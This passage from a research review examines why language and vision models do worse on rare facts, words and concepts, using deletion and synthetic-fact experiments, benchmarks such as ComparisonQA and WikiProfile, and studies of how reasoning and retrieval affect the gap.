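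For the same reason, Kandpal and colleagues expected that mixing in more diverse sources would do little to fill in the tail.

### Popularity as a stand-in

When counting an item's appearances in pretraining data is impractical, evaluators use its popularity instead. In an early example, PopQA, Mallen and colleagues (2022) used entities' popularity on Wikipedia and found that language models were much less reliable on unpopular entities. On *Head-to-Tail* (Sun and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of questions about head entities, 33.4% about torso entities and 19.0% about tail entities.

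Those scores combine wrong answers with refusals, since the prompt allowed models to answer "unsure". GPT-4 declined to answer about 36% of head questions and 65% of tail questions. When it did answer, it was right 63% of the time in the head and 54% in the tail, a much smaller drop than in its overall accuracy. Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model, declined a little over half of the questions in both groups, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from 35% in the head to 14% in the tail. GPT-4's accuracy therefore fell mostly because it declined more often, while Llama 2's fell mostly because it gave more wrong answers.

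GPT-4's scores also varied by subject. Its accuracy on films fell from 59.3% in the head to 10.9% in the tail. Its accuracy on books fell only from 22.8% to 16.9%, and it was slightly higher in the torso than in the head.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested newer models without fixed questions by asking each model to list everything it could about an entity as short statements. They measured precision as the share of those statements that Wikipedia or other web pages support, and recall as the share of facts from the same sources that the model's list covers. They sampled 200 entities from each of three groups, divided at 20 and 50 Wikidata statements per entity.

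| Model | Recall rate: low popularity | Middle | High | Precision: low popularity | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.242 | 0.285 | 0.387 | 0.757 | 0.745 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.362 | 0.512 | 0.510 | 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.075 | 0.059 | 0.081 | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.542 |

GPT-5.4's coverage was much lower for unpopular entities than for popular ones, but its precision was nearly as high. Checking only precision would have missed most of the effect of popularity. For DeepSeek V3.2, both coverage and precision rose with popularity, mainly between the middle and high groups. Llama 4 Scout's coverage was so low in every group that popularity made little difference.

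Part of the rise in recall rate may come from the prompt, which included guidance that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. A model that followed this guidance would write shorter lists for obscure entities even if it could recall more facts. The entities in the low-popularity group are also not very obscure, because every entity had to have a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least 10 Wikidata statements.

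How often a model gives an answer also affects its recall rate. When Giordano and Razniewski raised the reasoning effort of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, the model's recall rate rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, although its stored knowledge was the same. It returned an empty list for 90 of 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort.

Precision does fall in some other tests. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), where models write longer texts about entities, GPT-5's factual accuracy was 0.74–0.88 for popular entities and 0.50–0.63 for unpopular ones. The longer format may lead models to add claims they have too little information to support, whereas they can end a list at any point.

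Measured accuracy on rare subjects also depends on how the evaluator treats statements that can't be checked. *LLMpedia* (2026) examines about a million encyclopedia articles written by GPT-5-mini. For subjects with a Wikipedia article, the evidence confirmed 68.4% of statements and left 30.5% undecided. Of the subjects without one, 72% had usable web evidence, which confirmed 57.6% of statements about them and left 41.8% undecided. Accuracy is 11 points lower for the subjects without a Wikipedia article if undecided statements count as errors, but precision is about 98% for both groups if those statements are excluded. A subject's popularity affects how much evidence exists for checking a model's statements, as well as how much the model could learn about the subject.

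Popularity proxies such as page views and database entries are also weak at the rare end, because they measure how well known an entity is, not how often a particular fact about it appears. Counts of single entities have the same weakness, and in Kandpal and colleagues' data they did not predict accuracy on the rarest facts. Flat accuracy at the bottom of a popularity scale could therefore mean that the proxy no longer tracks how often the facts appear.

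### Why the curves don't establish cause

Rare items differ from common ones in ways other than frequency. A rare animal may look like several relatives, and an obscure fact may have an answer that is hard to guess. Well-known entities also have more written about them, which can help a model infer a fact that few documents state. Any of these differences could make accuracy rise with frequency, even if the number of times the model saw an item had little effect.

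Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rare questions are harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did GPT-Neo when given the right paragraph. That suggests rare questions are not harder to understand. But in *NanoKnow*, nanochat did better on frequent answers even when given supporting text, so the result may depend on the model or the questions. These tests also measure reading rather than recall, so they can't show that rare facts are as easy to memorise as common ones.

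Comparisons between models have a similar problem. As Smith and colleagues note, newer generations tend to be both larger and trained on better data, so a correlation with size partly reflects the better data.

An evaluator who knows that accuracy is low on items with fewer than 100 relevant documents can warn users about those items without knowing the cause. The cause matters to someone deciding whether to add more documents about rare subjects, because adding them will help only if the documents themselves improve accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by retraining a model without the relevant documents, and Udandarao and colleagues tested it by removing the training images most similar to the test set.

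## Experiments that test whether rarity itself causes the drop

Items that are rare in the training data usually differ from common ones in other ways. A question about an obscure composer may be harder than one about Mozart, or easier to misread. A plant may have a name that few people use or that also means something else. Language models tend to split a rare word into several tokens but keep a common word as one. A rare item may also have few similar items in the training data. Any of these differences could lower accuracy even if the number of occurrences had no effect, so researchers have tried to hold one or more of them fixed while varying frequency.

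### Deleting the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter language model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They sorted trivia questions into bins by how many relevant documents each question had, picked 100 questions from each bin, and deleted every document relevant to those questions. The deletions removed about 30% of C4. They then trained a second model on the remaining text and compared the two models' answers to the chosen questions.

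Both models answered the same questions, so differences in wording or difficulty can't explain the result. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that originally had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

The experiment shows that the deleted documents had helped with the well-documented questions, but it doesn't show how much more data would help the tail. Deletion takes a question from its original count down to zero, so for a question with five relevant documents it measures what those five contributed, which was very little. Someone who wants to improve the tail needs to know what happens between five documents and five hundred, but the experiment only removes documents. Inferring that 500 new documents would help a rare question as much as 500 helped a common one assumes that the two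 questions are equally easy to learn, which is the point in dispute.

The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues look only at questions whose documents they deleted, but shorter training would lower accuracy on those questions too. Questions with their documents intact would have been a better control. The effect of the shorter training is probably small, though. If accuracy rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in text, as it roughly did for BLOOM-176B, training on 30% less text lowers it by about 1.5 points.

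A more serious problem is that the deletion was broad. Only a third of the documents Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand contained the answer, so they must have also deleted a lot of general text about the same people and places. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from losing that text.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, use a narrower intervention. They start from a saved copy of a partly trained model, change only the documents in the next stretch of training that match a chosen set of facts, and rerun that stretch. For example, to test whether a model learns that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both places, they can edit or replace those documents and leave the rest of the data in its original order. Their results support the link between co-occurrence and what a model learns, but also show that co-occurrence is not the only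 cause and that existing ways of finding relevant documents don't fully explain a model's abilities. A model can presumably also learn from documents that the search misses, such as one that calls Paris "the French capital" without naming France.

### Adding documents about invented facts

Researchers can test whether rarity itself causes the drop by making up facts and choosing how often a model sees them. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. The researchers generated varied documents that express each fact in different words, mixed them into pretraining at different rates, and then asked multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was around chance with no documents and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents.

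This experiment gives better evidence about the tail than the deletion experiment. Nobody has written about Cultramive, so the model can't have learned about it from uncounted documents, and the well-documented and poorly documented facts are the same kind of invented fact. The curve still has the general shape that researchers found by counting real data, so differences in difficulty aren't needed to explain that shape. The curve for real data may not be as steep or as shallow as this one, because every document here expresses its fact, while many of the real documents that researchers count as relevant do not.

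*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted four fictional texts into the pretraining data of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The researchers adjusted the amount of inserted text during training to raise the model's probability for test sentences to a target. They estimate that robustly learning the facts in one text takes about 0.003% of the training data. At that rate, about 33,000 such texts would fill the whole training set, so a model of this size can't learn most of the long tail this way. However, the probability measure was noisy, and larger models may need less data per text.

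A model can also get a rare item wrong partly because it has seen a similar item more often. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) gave language models further training on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, varying how unequally the models saw the two people in each pair. The models then had to choose which person fitted a description. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, the more unequal the exposure, the more the model favoured the person it had seen more often.

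Extra text about real but obscure entities has worked less well. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training existing models on documents about entities of different frequencies. Gains on low-frequency entities were small and short-lived, and the models never learned some of these entities. Gains on high-frequency entities were larger but also faded as training went on. The paper concludes that learning a fact depends strongly on earlier exposure to the entity.

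A lack of earlier exposure can't be the whole explanation, since models learned about Cultramive without any. The training method may matter more. The continued-training study repeated its documents over many passes and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, whereas the study of invented facts mixed varied paraphrases into pretraining. None of these experiments compares the two methods on the same facts, so it remains unclear whether a developer could fix a gap in a model's knowledge of rare items as easily after pretraining as during it.

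### Whether rare questions are harder

When Kandpal and colleagues compared models with human readers, the people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The score measured how closely one person's answer matched those of four others, so it should have been lower on the rare questions if they were badly worded or ambiguous.

That is good evidence against ambiguity as the cause of the drop. But the annotators could read the source text, which Kandpal and colleagues think is shorter for rarer subjects, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the facts are equally easy to memorise or guess. Asking people to answer from memory wouldn't settle that, because people have also read less about obscure subjects.

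*ComparisonQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) controls the wording instead, by asking the same multiple-choice question about a well-known entity and a little-known one of the same type, such as two universities. GPT-4o-mini wrote the benchmark's 283,455 questions from descriptions in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Three experts judged 95.5% of a sample of 200 questions to be sound for both entities.

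All 16 models did worse on the little-known entities, by about 6 to 15 points in the main tests. With no example questions in the prompt, for instance, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.8%. Multiple choice also makes such differences look smaller. If a model guesses among the four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it gets a quarter of those questions right by chance, and the difference in knowledge is a third larger than the difference in accuracy.

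Zong and colleagues tried to catch lucky guesses with a second round. If a model was right but unsure, or wrong but confident, they asked it to judge four statements as true or false and gave credit only if it judged all four correctly. The table shows accuracy when the prompt included example questions.

| Model | First round: well-known | First round: little-known | After second round: well-known | After second round: little-known |
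| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 86.5% | 79.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.8% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.6% | 61.0% | 65.1% | 43.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 73.7% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 53.5% |

GPT-4o's gap more than triples, from 7 points to 24. Part of that increase comes from the scoring rule. If errors are independent, a model that judges each statement correctly 95% of the time gets all four right 81% of the time, while one that is correct 85% of the time gets all four right 52% of the time, so a 10-point difference becomes a 29-point one. The second round is good evidence that some first-round answers were guesses, but it exaggerates how much less the models know about obscure entities.

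Zong and colleagues overstate their case when they say that the design rules out every factor except frequency. They measure frequency by the number of relationships an entity has in DBpedia, not by how often it appears in any training set. The same question can also be harder for one entity than for another. The experts found that 9.4% of the sound questions in the sample had an answer that could be guessed from a name or from the question's wording. If such guessing is easier for well-known entities, it would add to the gap. Still, the wording is identical for well-known and obscure entities, so the kinds of question people ask about obscure things are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

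### Removing similar images

With images, a common concept is more likely to appear in a training picture that closely resembles a test picture. These near-copies could explain the log-linear trend, and the number of examples may have little effect by itself.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether near-copies of test samples in the training data explain why accuracy rises with concept frequency. From LAION-200M, a set of 200 million captioned images, they removed the 50 million samples most similar to the test sets and trained a CLIP model on the other 150 million. Overall accuracy was substantially lower than with the full set, but it still rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of concept frequency. Near-copies therefore raise scores but are not the main source of the trend.

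This control is weaker than deleting the documents for one question. Udandarao and colleagues removed images because they resembled the test images, and didn't set out to change how often particular concepts appeared. After the removal, a common concept still had more pictures than a rare one, and probably more varied ones. It might also be easier to recognise for reasons unrelated to its frequency, which the experiment would not reveal.

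They also found the trend in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated images with generated captions and a different mix of concepts from web data. This is some evidence against inherent difficulty as the explanation, because if some concepts were just hard to recognise, accuracy should not follow their counts in a collection with a new mix. The argument would be stronger if the researchers had compared concepts that are rare on the web but common in the synthetic set. Image generators also struggle to draw rare things such as the night snake, so some of the synthetic images of rare concepts may be wrong.

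### Rare names for common things

A concept can be common in the training data even when the name a test uses for it is rare. ImageNet has a category called "cash machine", but captions in LAION use "ATM" ten times as often. When Parashar and colleagues replaced "cash machine" with "ATM" and had the same CLIP-type model classify the same images, accuracy on the category rose.

They then did this for every category, using the most frequent of the synonyms they had gathered for their caption counts. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.6% to 66.0%. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on flower species, perhaps because many flowers have several names, but by only 0.7 points on ImageNet and 0.1 on dishes of food.

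Using each category's best-known name helped the rarest fifth of categories most. Across nine benchmarks, their accuracy rose from 52.5% to 56.9%, while that of the other categories rose from 65.7% to 67.8%. The gap between the two groups shrank from 13.2 points to 10.9, so on these figures unfamiliar names explain only about a sixth of the original gap.

Changing a name can also change how ambiguous it is. When Parashar and colleagues asked the image generator SD-XL for a "thorn apple", which is a flower, it drew an apple with thorns. With the name "datura", it drew the flower. The first failure looks more like a misreading of the name than a result of too few training pictures. Some frequent synonyms make things worse. If "tiger" were replaced with "big cat", a model could confuse it with the category "tabby cat". Parashar and colleagues filtered out such names and found this step crucial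 to the gains.

A low score on one name is therefore not enough to show that a model can't recognise the thing. Trying a few synonyms takes little effort and no retraining.

### Rare words in familiar grammar

White and Arase varied how common the words were while keeping the grammar the same. For each of the 67 tests in BLiMP, an existing grammar benchmark, they generated 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences with common nouns, verbs and adjectives, 1,000 with rare ones, and 1,000 with very rare ones. They left words such as "the" and "who" unchanged.

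Overall accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 points lower on very rare words than on common ones, but the change varied widely between tests. Accuracy rose by a median of 0.4 points in morphology, which is mostly about matching singular with singular and plural with plural. It fell by 2.7 points in syntax and 2.8 in semantics.

Accuracy fell most where a model has to know something about the particular word. In one test of the passive, it dropped by 14.1 points from 79.9%. A typical pair contrasts "Splicers weren't readjusted" with "Splicers weren't flounced". The second is wrong because "flounce" doesn't take an object, which a model can't tell from the word's form. Accuracy at matching "himself" or "herself" to a noun fell by 7.5 points, since the model has to know whether the noun refers to a man or a woman.

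Rare words improved accuracy in some cases. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", "sergeants have" would sound natural, which can lead a model to choose "have" instead of "has". Rare nouns cause this problem less often, and accuracy on one test of this kind rose by 9.1 points with them.

White and Arase also checked some other explanations for the falls. Sentences with very rare words split into about 14 tokens, against 10 for those with common words. But when they compared only pairs of similar token length, the average fall grew from 1.5 points to 2.4, so splitting doesn't explain it. Odd combinations of words are not a large factor either. In the sentences with very rare words, 86% of neighbouring word pairs never occurred in a big collection of American English, compared with 18% in those with common words, yet accuracy barely changed.

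Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On the kinds of grammar where models had declined, the speakers' choices were 97.7% correct with common words and 87.7% with very rare ones, and the share of pairs they couldn't decide rose from 16% to 33%. When the models answered yes or no to whether a sentence was acceptable, their decline on this sample was 6.7 points, or 4.2 counting only the pairs that at least two speakers answered as intended. White and Arase take this as a sign that some generated pairs were unclear. But the speakers often said they didn't know the words, so the filter also removed some of the rarity the test was meant to study.

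The small overall effect is also limited evidence about rarity, because a model may have had plenty of chances to learn even the very rare words. These words have Zipf values of 1.2 to 2.2, or about 16 to 160 occurrences per billion words of general English. They are rare compared with "book", but a trillion words of similar text would contain each of them at least 16,000 times.

*LongTail-Swap* tests words that a model has seen only a few times, identified by counting words in the models' own training sets of 10 million and 100 million words. The test of meaning swaps two equally frequent words between sentences. For example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" becomes "The boat is sleeping on the mat", and the model should prefer the original. A second test swaps different forms of a word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and a third swaps singular and plural forms.

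If a word occurs only once, the training text may not contain enough information to learn what it means. To exclude such cases, the researchers replaced the word with the made-up word "blick", showed a much larger language model one training sentence that contained it, and asked which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept an item only if the large model solved four versions of this puzzle. Missing information alone therefore does not explain the small models' failures, although the large model knew far more English to begin with.

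The table shows how far average accuracy fell from words that occur at least 512 times to the rarest bin. Chance is 50%.

| Test | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Word form | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |

As in White and Arase's tests, agreement suffers least, but accuracy falls much more here. The smaller counts and the smaller models could both contribute. Accuracy on words that occurred once still stayed above chance. The models may have derived part of a word's meaning from its pieces, or one occurrence may be enough to learn something.

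Models trained on 100 million words also did better on rare words than models trained on 10 million, even when the rare words had occurred equally often in both training sets. Since the number of occurrences can't explain the difference, the other 90 million words must have helped, probably because the models learned more from them about the contexts in which the rare words appear.

### Learning a rare pattern from common ones

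In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested this kind of help with a deletion experiment on grammar. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which a singular "a" goes with a plural noun. They found 2,448 examples in a training set of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its utterances. A model passed a test item only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four incorrect versions, so random choices would pass 6.25% of the time.

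Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of the items. Misra and Mahowald then removed all 2,448 examples, repeated other sentences to keep the amount of training the same, and trained new models. These passed 47%. The examples clearly mattered, but the models had learned much of the pattern without them. (In case the search had missed a few hundred examples, the researchers ran a check that simulated this, and their conclusions did not change.)

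They also replaced the examples with a word order that English doesn't allow, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this order passed 37% of the tests on it, while models trained without any examples of the real construction passed 47% of the tests on that construction. How well a pattern fits the rest of the language can therefore matter more than how often it occurs.

The models learned the construction partly from related phrases such as "a few days is all we need", which also treat a plural amount as singular. When Misra and Mahowald removed those as well, the models rated new examples of the construction as 36.5% less likely on average. Removing an equal amount of other text did almost no further harm. The models also learned more from examples with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns than from a narrower set that kept repeating the same ones.

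A trivia question leaves less room for this. Other poets' birthplaces are little help in working out where Dante was born.

### Which rare items the evidence covers

The causal evidence is strongest for arbitrary facts, where researchers have both deleted and added training documents while keeping the questions comparable. However, the models were small by current standards. Kandpal and colleagues' had 4.8 billion parameters, and OLMo-2-1B has about one billion. The experiments make it very likely that more documents about an obscure fact would help a large model too, but we can't predict from them how many it would need.

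The evidence on grammar comes from English and mainly covers patterns that common words also follow. Rarity does little harm on these patterns unless the model needs to know something specific about the rare word. Learning what a word means is more like learning an arbitrary fact, which is consistent with the large drops in accuracy that *LongTail-Swap* reports for the meanings of rare words.

The evidence is weakest for images. Removing similar pictures and changing names rule out simpler explanations, but neither varies the number of pictures of one concept while holding everything else fixed. ImageNet-LT is closer to an experiment because the number of images kept in each category was chosen, but it compares different categories, not the same category at several sizes. To find out whether more pictures of night snakes would fix the problem, researchers would need to train models on different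 numbers of them, then do the same for a common snake and check whether the two accuracy curves match.

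## Whether models lack rare facts or fail to recall them

The usual explanation for a language model's low score on rare facts is that it never learned them, and the evidence for this is strong. Accuracy rises with the number of relevant training documents, falls when researchers delete those documents, and rises when they add documents about invented facts. Larger models also do better on rare facts, while newer models of the same size are hardly better than older ones, as one would expect if small models lacked the capacity to store more facts. If this explanation is right, developers need more documents or more parameters.

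However, a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but can't recall it. Extra documents could help in both cases, because they give the model more chances to store the fact and show it in more wordings and contexts, which may make it easier to recall from an unfamiliar question. So even the experiments that show frequency matters don't show whether it affects storage or recall.

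### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall. It has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions about each. Two questions test whether the model has encoded the fact, four test whether it can recall it, and four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

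One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. In the first encoding test, the model gets the original Wikipedia text up to just before Paterson's name and has to continue it. A chat model might continue the text in some other reasonable way, so the second test gives the same passage but ends it with a question about the bassist.

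The recall questions leave out the passage. Two direct questions, worded differently, ask which bassist formed the band with the three musicians, and two reverse questions ask which band Paterson formed with them.

Each model answers every question eight times, and another language model marks the answers. The grade for a question is

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

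Partly right answers, and answers the marker can't judge, don't count. A model has *encoded* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tests. It *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

The models take the recall questions with and without *thinking*, which means writing out intermediate reasoning before answering. They take the encoding tests only without it, because a model that reasons might work out the answer from other facts. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles for each model:

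- Direct recall: the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Recall failure: it has encoded the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- Encoding failure: it has not encoded the fact and doesn't know it.
- Inference without encoding: it fails the encoding tests but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps because it worked out the answer or because the tests missed something.

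Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for six of them. Gemma 3 is Google's family of smaller open-weight models, here with 27 billion, 4 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
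| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them, so most of their errors were on facts they had encoded. The conclusion held when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99.

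The size of the recall problem depends on the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. GPT-5 could answer both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for only 65%. Someone who asked only the direct questions would see about half as many failures.

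The reverse questions give some separate evidence of failed recall, because the models could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce. When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

### Rare and popular pages

These are Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed Wikipedia pages.

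| | Least-viewed fifth | Most-viewed fifth | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 points |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 points |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

The other leading models showed the same pattern, often with a recall gap of more than 25 points.

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded and could directly recall about 60% of all facts from the least-viewed pages and 84% from the most-viewed (the product of the first two rows). If it had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, and recalled the extra ones at the same rate as other rare facts, the 24-point gap would shrink by only about 3 points. Failed recall therefore accounts for most of the gap for this model and these facts.

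Rarity still affects encoding, and proportionally more than it affects recall. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 5.5% of the rare facts and 0.5% of the popular ones, a ratio of eleven to one. Of the facts it had encoded, it failed to recall 36.7% of the rare ones and 15.4% of the popular ones, a ratio of a little over two to one. Missing knowledge causes few errors here because few of these facts are missing, but it could cause many more on a harder set of facts.

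### Could the passage give the answer away?

In the encoding test, the paragraph of context may help a model guess facts it never stored. If so, those guesses count as encoded facts, and some apparent recall failures are due to missing knowledge.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that the passage doesn't reveal. For example, they would reject "South Africa" as the missing words in a sentence about an airline based in Johannesburg. The results for small models are also reassuring, since Gemma 3 1B was given the same passages and passed the encoding tests on only about 14% of the facts. But a larger model can guess more accurately by combining clues in the passage with what it learned in training. Passages about events that happened after a model's training data end would make a better control, since the model could only pass those tests by guessing.

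Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller hint and tested whether it helped only by narrowing the possible answers. They asked 16 open models ordinary trivia questions, then gave each model the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

A first token can still help a model guess the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about cities, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. They chose pairs where the model had considered the two tokens about equally likely, and used only questions where the right token wasn't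 among the model's leading candidates. If the hint only narrowed the options, a model asked about the Olympics should continue "L" (for London) as confidently as "P".

The four models in this test continued the correct start more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. So they had some stored information about answers they hadn't produced. But many of these correct preferences could have been guesses, and the models could rarely find the right start by themselves. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters, it usually remained more confident in its own wrong answer. The experiment supports failed recall in general, but it doesn't show that failed recall explains the difference between rare and common facts.

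### Rarer facts and smaller models

The WikiProfile facts are also not very rare. Each appears in the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page, and developers probably include Wikipedia in their training data. Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. They also used web searches to discard questions with more than one plausible answer, which may have removed some poorly documented subjects. The 95–98% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of the whole long tail these models have stored.

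Much of that tail has no Wikipedia page, including local history, minor court cases and the details of obsolete machinery. Even the best models missed most of the hardest questions in Li's test. Those scores alone don't show how many of the answers the models had stored, but the higher encoding failure rate on WikiProfile's least-viewed pages suggests that models are more likely to lack rarer facts.

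In small models, missing knowledge is a larger problem than failed recall. Gemma 3 4B had not encoded more than half of the WikiProfile facts, and in the three smallest Gemma models, the gap between rare and popular facts was not substantially larger for recall than for encoding. Kandpal and colleagues drew their conclusions from models released by 2022, most of them much smaller than today's best. Their explanation may well have been right for those models, even if it no longer fits GPT-5 on facts from Wikipedia.

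Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger helps it encode facts but not necessarily recall them. Their Gemma results only partly support this, because within that family the larger models both encoded more facts and recalled a larger share of the facts they had encoded. The share recalled directly was about 6% at 1 billion parameters, 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. Larger Gemma models did have more recall failures as a share of all facts, but the small ones had encoded so few facts that they had little to fail to recall.

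### How thinking helps

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know directly. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that models had not encoded. The difference should have been smaller if thinking mainly helped models work out or guess answers, although a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the related facts needed to work it out.

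Another possible explanation is that thinking makes answers more varied, so a correct one turns up more often by luck. In that case, models should answer more questions correctly at least once in eight attempts, but not become more reliable. The models trained to think did become more reliable. However, when Calderon and colleagues prompted the Gemma models to reason step by step, they answered more questions correctly at least once but were consistently correct on fewer.

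Surprisingly, reasoning helps models answer questions that involve no steps, such as where a band played its first concert. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons by manipulating Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning before it answered. The first is extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of short factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Genuine reasoning reached about 28% and 57%, so on a single attempt most of the gain came from the extra computation.

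The second reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach, an effect that is clearer over many attempts. The model answered incorrectly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning. When the researchers gave it the facts it had listed while reasoning, including the earlier kings but not the statement naming the tenth, it answered correctly.

The model also generates these related facts itself, so they can be false. When all the facts in its reasoning were true, its final answer was correct 41.4% of the time on the first set of questions and 71.1% on the second. When at least one was false, these rates fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. This is partly because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. This problem may be more common with obscure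 subjects, since the related facts are often obscure too.

Thinking narrowed the gap between rare and popular facts in eight of the 13 models tested on WikiProfile, including all the strongest. It removed about two-fifths of the gap for Gemini 3 Pro. Better training might narrow the gap further. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve it.

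### What retrieval and web search change

A model doesn't need to have stored a fact if it can look it up. In *retrieval*, a separate program searches a collection of documents and adds the most promising passages to the prompt. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues tried this with the GPT-Neo models, using BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives more weight to unusual words. Adding BM25's top three Wikipedia paragraphs raised accuracy at every frequency, most of all on rare questions. But BM25 was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for questions with few relevant documents.

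Many newer search programs use neural networks to compare questions and passages by meaning, and their frequency gap can be much larger. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the top ten passages contained the answer to questions from PopQA. With NV-Embed, a strong neural retriever, the answer appeared for 89.9% of questions about frequent entities and 55.0% of questions about rare ones. With BM25, which matches words, the figures were 53.8% and 62.6%. Asked where Pope John XIX was born, one neural retriever returned a passage about a church leader called John X. An unusual name is a good search term for a program that matches words, but a neural network that has seldom seen the name may confuse it with similar ones.

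Zhang and colleagues trained Contriever, a neural retriever, on extra questions about rare entities, which raised its success rate on those entities to 74.5%. The next table shows how often GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered correctly with each retriever. RPDR is the improved version of Contriever.

| Retriever | Rare (10–100) | Middle (100–10,000) | Frequent (over 10,000) | Gap, rare to frequent |
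| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.7% | 36.4% | 50.3% | 27.6 points |
| BM25 | 30.5% | 31.8% | 42.6% | 12.1 points |
| Contriever | 29.7% | 41.5% | 52.7% | 23.0 points |
| RPDR | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.1% | 10.7 points |

BM25 and RPDR narrow the gap between frequent and rare entities by similar amounts, but half of BM25's effect comes from worse answers about frequent entities. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, so evaluators need to report the score for each frequency bucket as well.

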